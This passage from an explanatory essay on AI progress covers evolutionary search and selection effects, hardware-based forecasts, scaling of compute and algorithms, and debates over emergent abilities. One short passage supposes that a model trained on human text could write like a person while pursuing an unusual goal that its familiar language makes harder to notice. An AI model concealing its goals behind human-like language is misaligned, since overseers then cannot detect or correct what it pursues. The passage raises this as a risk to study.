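A few researchers have nevertheless returned to evolutionary methods for large models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, a 2025 paper by Xin Qiu and colleagues, used one to fine-tune language models with billions of weights. The program made about 30 copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy on a task, moved the original towards the changes that scored well, and repeated the process. The models had already learned language through gradient descent and the search only adjusted them, so this was not a small rerun of biological evolution.

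### A million planets

These estimates assume that one run of evolution is enough. Suppose a million planets have life. Intelligence might evolve so easily that half of them produce a civilisation, or so rarely that only one does. In either case, scientists would find that evolution had produced intelligence on their own planet. Because of this observation selection effect, we can't straightforwardly infer from our own existence which case we are in.

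The selection effect doesn't apply to most of what evolution has produced. Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use. Suppose that 1% of planets like ours have animals with sonar according to one theory, and 90% according to another. Finding sonar on Earth is 90 times as likely under the second theory, so it is strong evidence for that theory. We can reason this way because a civilisation could have arisen on a planet without sonar. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because any civilisation will find intelligence on its own planet.

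If intelligence evolved on Earth by luck, a computer search might have to simulate many planets before one produced it. At one success per million planets, Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP rises to 10⁴⁷ on average. At one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, Shulman and Bostrom's example of intelligence being hard to evolve, no conceivable computer would be enough. Faster hardware can therefore make the search feasible only if the odds against intelligence evolving were fairly modest.

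### Octopuses, crows and locks

Abilities that evolved several times are better evidence, because selection effects only guarantee that we find them once, in our own ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved memory, tool use and visual communication independently of us. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. One named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants are another example of such abilities evolving independently.

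This makes it unlikely that learning, memory and tool use are extremely hard to evolve once an animal has a simple nervous system. But the common ancestor already had neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once. It may also have had some obscure feature that made its descendants' brains unusually easy to improve. Similarly, eyes evolved separately in many groups of animals, but all use a family of light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

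Octopus brains might also work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thinking, much as a chess program can't easily learn to do anything else. No other living species has reached our level, but this isn't strong evidence that the final stage is hard, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans have driven many species extinct and now occupy the niche that another tool-using species would need.

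The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took a large part of Earth's habitable lifetime to appear. If intelligence normally evolved quickly, we would probably have appeared much earlier. If it normally takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, it can evolve only on the rare planets where it happens to appear in time, and their inhabitants would expect to find that it appeared late. Carter concluded that intelligence is probably rare.

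The economist Robin Hanson explains the reasoning with locks. In his example, people each have one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Some of the locks would normally take ten or a hundred hours. In the successful attempts, all the hard locks take about the same time, because anyone who needed ten hours for one of them failed. The time left after the last lock is usually about as long as the time spent on each hard lock.

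A "hard step" is an evolutionary development that would normally take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. If intelligence requires *n* hard steps in sequence, the chance of completing them within time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period, with roughly 1.1 billion years left. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it appears this early or earlier is therefore 0.8ⁿ, which is 80% for one hard step, 51% for three, 21% for seven and about 1% for twenty. Based on this, Shulman thinks there were probably between zero and seven hard steps.

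The formula limits the number of hard steps but not how hard they were. A single step with a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ fits the timing about as well as one with a chance of one in ten. The formula does help show when hard steps are likely to have occurred. Only 6 million years separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees, so Shulman and Bostrom consider it very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in that period. They accept that the model can miss some kinds of bad luck. For example, most planets might quickly evolve a type of brain that can't be improved very far, which might then prevent better types from appearing.

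Early hard steps matter less to AI than late ones. Researchers don't have to evolve multicellular life, and they can dissect nervous systems instead of inventing them. If the last stage was easy, though, people could get less warning. Shulman notes that little time might pass between AI as capable as a mouse or a chimpanzee and AI as capable as a human.

### Two rules for reasoning from our own existence

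How much the selection effect matters depends on an unresolved dispute in probability. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers. If that group is everyone who lives in a civilisation, our situation is equally likely in the easy and hard versions of the million-planet universe, because everyone in the group lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. To judge how hard intelligence is to evolve, we then have to rely on the evidence from octopuses and from evolution's timing.

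Under the self-indication assumption, you should also favour theories on which more observers like you exist. Shulman illustrates this with a radio show that tosses a coin, then phones one random number if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails much more likely than heads, because tails made a call to you 100 times as likely. In the million-planet example, the easy universe has 500,000 civilisations and the hard one has only one. If you first thought the two universes equally likely, under this assumption you would favour the easy one by 500,000 to 1.

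The rule can outweigh almost any biological evidence that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who uses it should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve, even if the other evidence favoured extreme hardness by a trillion trillion to one. But the rule doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, because if intelligence appeared quickly on nearly every planet, few civilisations would arise as late as ours and still see no sign of aliens.

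Many people would see this as a reason to distrust the rule. The rule also implies that anyone who thinks there is even a tiny chance of a universe with infinitely many people like us must be certain that it exists. The self-sampling assumption is awkward too, because its answers depend on which group you choose.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument without defeating it. This seems right, though I would rely mostly on the evidence from animals. Octopuses and crows are reasonable evidence that the route from a simple nervous system to a clever animal isn't a one-in-a-billion accident. The evidence is much weaker for the steps before nervous systems and for the last step to human intelligence.

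### A claimed proof that learning human-like intelligence is infeasible

Other researchers argue that more computing could never be enough. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that creating human-like intelligence through machine learning is intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the problem's size that solving large cases becomes hopeless. For example, trying every setting of a row of 20 switches takes about a million attempts, but a row of 60 takes about 10¹⁸.

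They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect examples of how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, below some maximum length, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance, and she is allowed to fail sometimes. The researchers argue that if this easier version of the task is intractable, the real one must be too.

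The proof uses another problem, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable under standard assumptions. Suppose a box produces pairs, each with a string of zeros and ones and an answer of 0 or 1. You know that either a short, fast program can predict every answer, or no short program can do noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to decide which is true.

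Van Rooij and colleagues suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method that works. You could give it the pairs from the box, treating the strings as situations and the answers as behaviour, and then test the program it learned on new pairs. If the program beat guessing, a perfect program would have to exist, and if it didn't, there would almost certainly be none. This would quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

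The proof is flawed because Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, while the box can contain almost anything. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the same proof would show that a computer can't learn to recognise images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, which computers learned to do years ago. It would even show that a computer can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

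Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can use. For example, chess players mostly make legal moves, and the photographs people look at contain objects with edges and surfaces. Guerzhoy argues that the theorem really shows that no efficient method can learn every pattern a short program could produce, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

He considers repairing the proof by arguing that some human behaviour may be unlearnable, since people can follow almost any procedure with a pen and paper. For instance, someone might encrypt messages with a secret key, and no learning method could predict the result without the key. But another person couldn't predict it either, so a machine's failure would be little evidence about whether it had human-like intelligence. To repair the proof, someone would have to find an unlearnable part of human behaviour that matters.

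I think this reply defeats the proof, but it doesn't show that machines can learn human-like intelligence. Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved that they can, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved such a system is inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that current systems only seem human-like because people don't test them rigorously enough. This empirical claim could be true of some systems even though the theorem doesn't support it.

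Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, observes that Earth is a physical system that produced creatures capable of language. If producing such creatures is intractable, he argues, then either computer scientists are wrong in their nearly universal but unproven belief that some problems are much harder to solve than to check, or Earth was an extraordinarily unlikely success among many planets, which we see only because of a selection effect. He finds it easier to doubt the belief about computing.

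I don't think the choice is so clear. In a large enough universe, even an extremely unlikely success would happen somewhere, and only the people living there would be able to discuss it. Intractability also describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger, so we can infer little from it about a single case of fixed size, such as one planet.

Even a repaired proof would cover only systems that behave like people, and an alien intelligence might not. AlphaGo Zero, for example, became superhuman at Go without learning to imitate human players.

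## How far faster hardware explains progress in AI

Repeating evolution on computers would probably take more computation than any other way of producing a mind. From the 1970s onwards, some forecasters used a much smaller benchmark, the computation done by one human brain. They extrapolated the falling price of computing to estimate when machines would match the brain, and treated that date as a rough guide to when human-level AI might be possible.

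### Forecasts based on the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He judged that the retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected machines this fast to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

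In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his figure was 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s and that he raised it to 10¹³ in the 1980s. He raised it again in the 1990s, when he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. Between the last two estimates, he also cut the target price from $10,000 to $1,000. The goal had become 100 times harder, but his date hardly moved, because computing was getting cheaper faster than he had expected.

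Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second as a lower bound on the human brain's processing power. For an upper bound, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get roughly 10¹⁷. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024.

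The inventor Ray Kurzweil chose a figure in between. In The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he puts the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expects $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020. His book from the same year predicts that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 and that a "singularity", a profound transformation of human capability, will come in about 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he chose 2045 because by then the computing capacity people produce each year would be a billion times that of all human brains combined. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the transformation should need a billion times as much rather than, say, an equal amount.

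In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) says he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but he does not commit to an estimate of the brain's computing power. He describes a 1992 workshop where a few people thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain, and a few others thought the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, the first gap would close in 15 years and the second in 50.

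### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecaster | Operations per second | When the hardware was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, lower bound | 10¹⁴ | Supercomputer, 2004–2008 | Reached by 2005 |
| Bostrom, upper bound | 10¹⁷ | Supercomputer, 2015–2024 | Reached by 2018 |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 machine, 2020s | About right for speed, far off for memory |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 machine, around 2020 | Too optimistic by a factor of about 200 |

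Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, launched in 2025, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for 32-bit numbers. Its list price was $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money, so Moravec's forecast of speed was very good. But he also thought a brain-sized machine would need 100 million megabytes of memory, and the card has about 1/3,000 of that. Kurzweil's forecast was less accurate. He predicted 100 times the speed at an earlier date, but in 2020, $1,000 bought about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Less precise arithmetic runs faster, but not fast enough to reach the speed he predicted.

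The hardware forecasts were therefore fairly good overall, but a poor guide to when AI would improve. When IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed the lower bound in 2005, Bostrom noted in a postscript that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

One reason is that the forecasters mostly estimated how fast a computer must be to run a mind, but training a system takes far more computing than running it. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Blue Gene/L, at 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would have needed nearly 40 years to do that, even with the training program, and about 60,000 years to train Grok 4.

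Some of the forecasters allowed for a delay. Vinge expected software to need many false starts, so that superhuman AI would come only after hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, expected machines running at 10¹⁴ instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, decades after he expected such machines to be cheap. In 2008 Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than half.

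Kurzweil's predicted date for a machine passing the Turing test has held up better than his price predictions. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, instructed to play a character, picked the model as the human 73% of the time. A longer test with expert judges would be harder to pass. But Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain in detail, and most of it did not.

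### Lanier's objection and Kurzweil's reply

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, accepted that hardware was improving exponentially but denied that software was keeping up. *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) gives the example of a program that once took about an hour to index the files on his laptop. Ten years later, on a much faster laptop, the job took all night.

Part of the reason is mathematical. Suppose a program compares every file with every other file. With 1,000 files there are about 500,000 pairs, and with 10,000 about 50 million, so ten times as many files take 100 times as much work. Lanier also blamed old code that nobody could afford to replace, and software's tendency to fail completely when something is slightly wrong, which he called brittleness.

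He was unsure whether people just write bad software or software is unwieldy by nature. He suspected the second might be true, because in every system he knew of, the parts that change quickly don't change very much. Germs soon become resistant to a drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He therefore doubted that a neural network could grow with Moore's law until it had a flash of insight and rewrote its own operating system.

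Lanier didn't expect evolution to solve the problem either. Researchers had spent more than a decade evolving software. They had some impressive results but had found nothing that made software better in general. He also complained that many AI researchers hoped useful programs would evolve but no longer seemed to care how those programs might work.

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) replied that Lanier was being nostalgic. In 1985 a speech recognition program cost $5,000 and recognized 1,000 words, and by 2001 a much more accurate one cost $50 and recognized 100,000. Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the amount of computing a dollar bought doubled about every year. If both trends lasted 30 years, programmers would become 32 times as productive and computing a billion times cheaper. His figures support Lanier's claim that software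 lags far behind hardware, but not the claim that software barely improves.

His better argument was that people don't have to write all of an intelligent system by hand. Neural networks and similar methods organise themselves, so they can behave in complex ways without being as brittle as ordinary programs. He pointed out that the useful part of the human genome fits into about 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word took up, yet it is enough to start building a brain.

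A short program can still be extremely hard to find. There are 2¹⁸⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of 23 million bytes, and evolution took a very long time to reach ours. Kurzweil agreed with Lanier that one huge evolutionary program would get stuck on mediocre solutions. He proposed copying the brain's methods instead, which he thought would provide the software by around 2030.

Kurzweil and Lanier were each partly right. A language model can usually handle a misspelled question that would have stopped an older program, which supports Kurzweil's view of learned systems. Lanier underestimated how much a neural network could improve by getting larger. But he had said only that Moore's law wouldn't be enough without unforeseen intellectual achievements, and the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, was arguably one.

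### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, argues that researchers have repeatedly wasted effort by building their own knowledge into AI systems. He says this knowledge always helps at first, but as computing gets cheaper, general methods that can use more computing power overtake the handcrafted ones.

His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s, some speech researchers wrote programs based on what they knew about words and the human vocal tract. Programs that relied more on statistics and computing did better, and neural networks later did better still with even less human knowledge. Moravec had noticed the same trend in 1998. On computers that ran 10 million instructions per second, the good programs for reading printed text used hand-designed detectors for letter shapes. Programs that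 learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers were ten times faster.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton names search and learning as the two general methods that matter most. He uses "search" mainly to mean looking ahead through possible moves, as a chess program does, so he isn't arguing for rerunning evolution.

He also claims that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that people should stop looking for simple descriptions of how minds represent things such as space or objects and build into AI systems only methods that can discover this complexity. If he is right, people could understand a learning algorithm completely and still have no short explanation of what it learned. This fits the evidence from language models fairly well, but the circles in the modular addition network show that what a network learns is sometimes simple.

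Biology gives Sutton's view some support. Bostrom describes an experiment in which researchers redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and that part became sensitive to visual features. Much of the brain may therefore consist of general learning machinery instead of specialised designs.

Sutton's essay is less convincing as a complete history of AI. He chose four fields where the lesson holds, and researchers still contribute knowledge by designing networks and choosing their data. It was also hard to tell in advance which general method would scale. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects a network's error, worked for up to a few thousand neurons but didn't scale well. Companies now use it to train networks with hundreds of billions of weights.

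### Cheaper chips, more chips and more money

Sutton attributes the lesson mainly to the falling cost of computing, but researchers benefit from cheaper computing only if their budgets fall more slowly than its price. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Moravec explains why AI researchers were stuck with about a million instructions per second for decades. They used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Computing had become about 1,000 times cheaper, but researchers also had 1,000 times less to spend on each machine.

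Faster chips explain only a small part of the growth in computing used to train AI since 2020. Grok 4, from 2025, took about 1,600 times as much computing to train as GPT-3, from 2020. Epoch AI estimates that chips improve by 49% a year, which accounts for a factor of about seven over five years. The remaining factor of about 220 came mostly from using more chips for longer, which costs more money.

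Moravec didn't expect anyone to spend as much on computing as AI companies now do. He thought nobody would dedicate a $20 million supercomputer to developing one artificial human when there were millions of real ones. Companies are willing to pay because, as he also pointed out, a machine's learning can be copied, so they can train a model once and sell its services to millions of customers.

The earlier fall in computing prices was still essential. Bostrom mentions a supercomputer, ordered in 1998 for $85 million, that would perform 10¹³ operations per second, or about 10²¹ over three years of continuous use. Training Grok 4 in three years would have taken about 500,000 of these machines and cost around $45 trillion, more than the world economy produced in 1998.

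### What is happening to transistors

People have predicted the end of Moore's law many times. Moravec recalls that in the mid-1970s, experienced engineers published detailed reasons why chips couldn't improve much further, but improvement then sped up. Bostrom, however, thought the law had little predictive power beyond about 2012.

Moore's law in the strict sense has slowed considerably. In late 2025 TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of chips, began mass production of what it calls 2-nanometre chips, a name that no longer matches the size of any part. TSMC says a typical design fits about 15% more transistors into the same area than it did in the previous main generation, which entered mass production two years earlier, whereas Moore's 1975 forecast was a doubling in that time. The new chips also use about 25% to 30% less power at the same speed.

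Engineers now find much of the extra performance elsewhere. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors. Its successor has 208 billion, mainly because it joins two large pieces of silicon. Designers also use less precise numbers, specialise chips for neural-network calculations, and connect thousands of chips to work as one machine. Bostrom anticipated some of this in 2000, when he wrote that forecasters should track how much computing a fixed sum buys instead of the speed of individual processors.

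### Better algorithms

Researchers have also found ways to get the same performance from less computing. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. Their plausible range was 5 to 14 months. This sounds fairly narrow, but it makes an enormous difference over time. Applied to the five years between GPT-3 and Grok 4, it gives:

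| Source of improvement over five years | Factor |
|---|---|
| More computing per dollar | About 7 |
| More spending | About 220 |
| Better algorithms | About 20 to 4,000 |

Cheaper hardware is the smallest factor in the table, even using the low end of the range for algorithms. But the factors aren't fully independent. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the algorithmic improvements on small models and could explain only a small part of the estimated progress. Most of what they could explain came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over the previous design grows with the amount of computing, so a researcher with a small computer would have benefited much less. Researchers also need a lot of computing to test new ideas, so bigger budgets probably lead to better algorithms.

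Benchmarks for language models don't capture everything people care about, so an estimate based on them could overstate or understate progress in areas such as reasoning. But if even the low estimate is roughly right, faster chips alone can't explain the progress in AI since 2020.

### What today's systems owe to human data

A language model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, nearly all of it written by people, at least for earlier models. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) call this the era of human data and expect future systems to learn mostly from their own experience.

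*Welcome to the Era of Experience* says that the knowledge AI can extract from human data is rapidly approaching a limit in mathematics, coding and science (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*). Developers already also train models by trial and error, on problems whose answers a computer can check. This approach, called reinforcement learning, was behind AlphaGo and, more recently, the language models that reason before they answer, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*.

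In June 2025, Sutton argued that language models couldn't generate new knowledge through experience the way a baby does (NUS News, *Experience beats knowledge*, 2025). The proofs of autumn 2026 make it hard to argue that such systems produce no new knowledge. But some of that success probably came from trial and error with a reliable checker, which is closer to what Sutton recommends than copying text is.

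The success of these systems is good evidence that computing power matters. It is much weaker evidence for the evolutionary route, even though both involve solutions that nobody wrote. Engineers designed the networks and trained them by gradient descent instead of blind variation. The training text came from minds that evolution had already produced, so a language model benefits from that long search without repeating it.

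Because language models are trained on human text, their success also doesn't show how likely intelligence was to evolve. If intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet could still write billions of pages and train a language model on them. The model would work just as well as if intelligence were common.

A system that became generally intelligent without human data would be better evidence. AlphaGo Zero is the nearest example so far in this history, but its designers gave it the exact rules and a clear definition of winning, and it learned only Go.

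### Whether human text makes AI less foreign

Training on human text probably makes a system's concepts more familiar to people, because a language model needs some grasp of promises, embarrassment and birthdays to predict what people will write about them. A system that learned only from its own experiments might sort things in ways that no person would recognise.

But the overlap need not be complete, as Pierucci and colleagues argue. A reader of ten million cookbooks might notice patterns that no cook has noticed. Similarly, a model that has to predict what chemists, poets and schoolchildren write may develop distinctions that none of them use.

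Training on human text does less to make a model's goals or its mix of abilities familiar. Developers can train a model to write like a person but pursue a goal few people would have, and the familiar language could make that goal harder to notice.

Training by trial and error rewards whatever works, so it does less to keep a system close to human methods. If developers rely more on this kind of training, language models might abandon some human ways of reasoning for better ones, as AlphaGo Zero did with human corner openings. This seems most likely in subjects where a computer can check the answer and nobody has to follow the argument.

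## Whether new abilities appear suddenly

Computing power for AI has grown fairly steadily, but the resulting abilities might not grow as steadily. If a model fails completely at a task and a slightly larger one does it well, people who tested only the smaller model would have no warning. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how often this happens, and much of the disagreement is about how to score the tests.

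### The original examples

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. The GPT-3 models, for instance, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until the version with 13 billion weights, which took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, but some models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

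One of their cases shows how hard prediction was. In a test called Word in Context, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general type, with about eight times as much computing, and it did better than chance.

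The model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed, though. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance where GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this.

### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a mistake in one step doesn't affect the others, the chance of full success is *p*¹⁰.

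| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

When *p* rises from 0.7 to 0.95, the average number of correct steps goes up by about a third, but full success becomes about 21 times as likely. A short test exaggerates the effect. A model with *p* = 0.5 succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, so on a test of 100 questions it will usually score zero and seem to have no ability.

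This is the main point of the reply by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. They tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for exact answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they scored the same answers by how many pieces of text needed changing to correct them, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model sometimes got the whole answer right, and did so more often than chance would predict.

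Multiple-choice questions can produce the same effect, even though they have no steps. Suppose three increasingly large models give the right answer to a two-option question a probability of 30%, 45% and 55%. A marker who looks only at the option each model rates most likely will record wrong, wrong and right. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between the model's probability and 1, falls from 0.49 to 0.30 to 0.20. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored another family of models with the Brier score, and its apparent jumps disappeared.

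"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that supplied many of the original examples of emergent abilities. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, which gave credit only for an exact match or a correct first choice. The researchers then produced a jump on purpose, using a family of image networks that improved smoothly with size. When they counted an image as correct only if the network's error on it was below a cutoff, the larger networks suddenly seemed to acquire a new ability.

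Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they measured the models' loss, which is lower when a model gives the right answer a higher probability. Among small models, the loss improved with size while scores stayed flat. They thought this showed that models could improve without scoring higher, but they couldn't use the loss to predict when scores would rise.

The reply is convincing about many of the published graphs. But Schaeffer and colleagues say they aren't ruling out emergent abilities in language models, and sometimes an all-or-nothing score is the right one. For example, a phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person. If a task is useful, or dangerous, only when every step works, slow progress on the steps can still produce a fairly sudden change in what people can do with the model. People could anticipate that change by measuring progress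 on the steps, but they would have to know which steps to measure.

### Jumps that better scoring doesn't remove

Later studies found jumps that remain under smoother scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues used MMLU and a similar Chinese exam to test models saved at different stages of training. They measured accuracy and two smoother scores, the Brier score and the probability each model gave to the right answer. All three improved noticeably only after the model's loss on its training text fell below a certain level, so Du and colleagues propose defining an emergent ability by loss instead of model size.

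This answers the scoring objection for those two exams. It helps only a little with prediction, because researchers find an ability's threshold by watching the ability appear. Once they know the threshold, they could reasonably look for a similar one in the next family of models.

Chance also affects whether a model learns a task. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues, compared training runs that differed in their random starting weights. The runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned the task and one that had not. In one test, models had to add longer numbers than they had trained on. The two clusters remained even when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the model's worst loss on any single token of the answer.

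An average can hide this pattern. If three runs out of ten score 90% and the other seven score 5%, the average is about 30%, although no run scored close to that. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models land in the high-scoring group more often. Suppose a small model succeeds in 10% of runs and a larger one in 60%. A developer who trains each model once has a 54% chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed, and could easily conclude that the ability requires the larger size.

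*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looked for the cause in Pythia, a public family of language models, using five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights and ten differently seeded training runs at each size. Abilities appeared sharply, at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned the attention pattern that the task depended on. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier tokens to process the current one. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), researchers accepted the criticism of test scores and used continuous internal measurements instead, but still reported abrupt changes.

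These are better candidates for real jumps in ability than GPT-3's arithmetic, but the models are tiny by current standards. It is also necessary to examine a model's inner workings before deciding whether an ability appeared suddenly, because the network that learned to add by rotating around circles had begun to form its method long before its score jumped.

Another criticism is that many apparently separate abilities have one source. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work attributing them to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. If that's right, a single improvement could raise scores on dozens of tests at about the same time, and it would appear dozens of times on a list of emergent abilities. An October 2026 textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still describes the suddenness as contested.

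### Predicting an ability before it appears

Researchers can predict a model's loss fairly well from its size, its data and the computing used to train it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that predictions of scores on particular tasks have been much less reliable. One reason is that developers train models further after the main training, which can bring out abilities the model already had in some form. Two models that used similar amounts of computing can therefore perform very differently. The paper therefore estimates the best performance attainable with a given amount of computing, rather than the average.

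A more precise method works in small models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in a text. If a letter mentions "Dr Okafor" once, a model with this ability will predict "Okafor" when "Dr" appears again. Earlier research had shown that the ability depends on a component that passes on information about the previous token.

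The researchers trained 30 transformers with the same configuration but different random starts. The best published method predicted that all of them would gain the ability at the same time. But the models gained it in almost exactly the order in which they formed the component, with a correlation of 0.977. The warning typically came 975 training steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training run.

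They then fixed their prediction rule before testing it on two new set-ups. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten runs with a wider model and in nine out of ten with a different artificial language, with no false alarms. To try to break the rule, they invented a language in which the component was useful for another reason, and they stopped the models from developing induction. The simple rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs, while a stricter rule that combined the component with further evidence of the mechanism raised none.

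This is a strong result, but the warning in this experiment depended on somebody already having worked out how the ability works. The result applies to small models and to abilities that people have named and studied. If nobody has thought of an ability, there is no known component to watch.

### A steady index and a leaping score

Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, can seem to improve steadily or suddenly depending on the test. The best model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after it. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The best score on it rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September.

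The table compares five models. Their ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the Standard harness, the software ARC Prize uses to give every company's model the same minimal set-up. Four of the index values come from Epoch AI's trend data, and the fifth, for GPT-6 Astra, comes from Epoch's September page on that model.

| Model | Epoch index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 0.4% |
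| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 62.7% |

Both trends can be real because a test score usually follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the researchers build an index of mathematical ability from the formula

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model far below the difficulty level scores close to zero, and moderate improvements hardly show. Near that level, the same improvement raises the score a lot.

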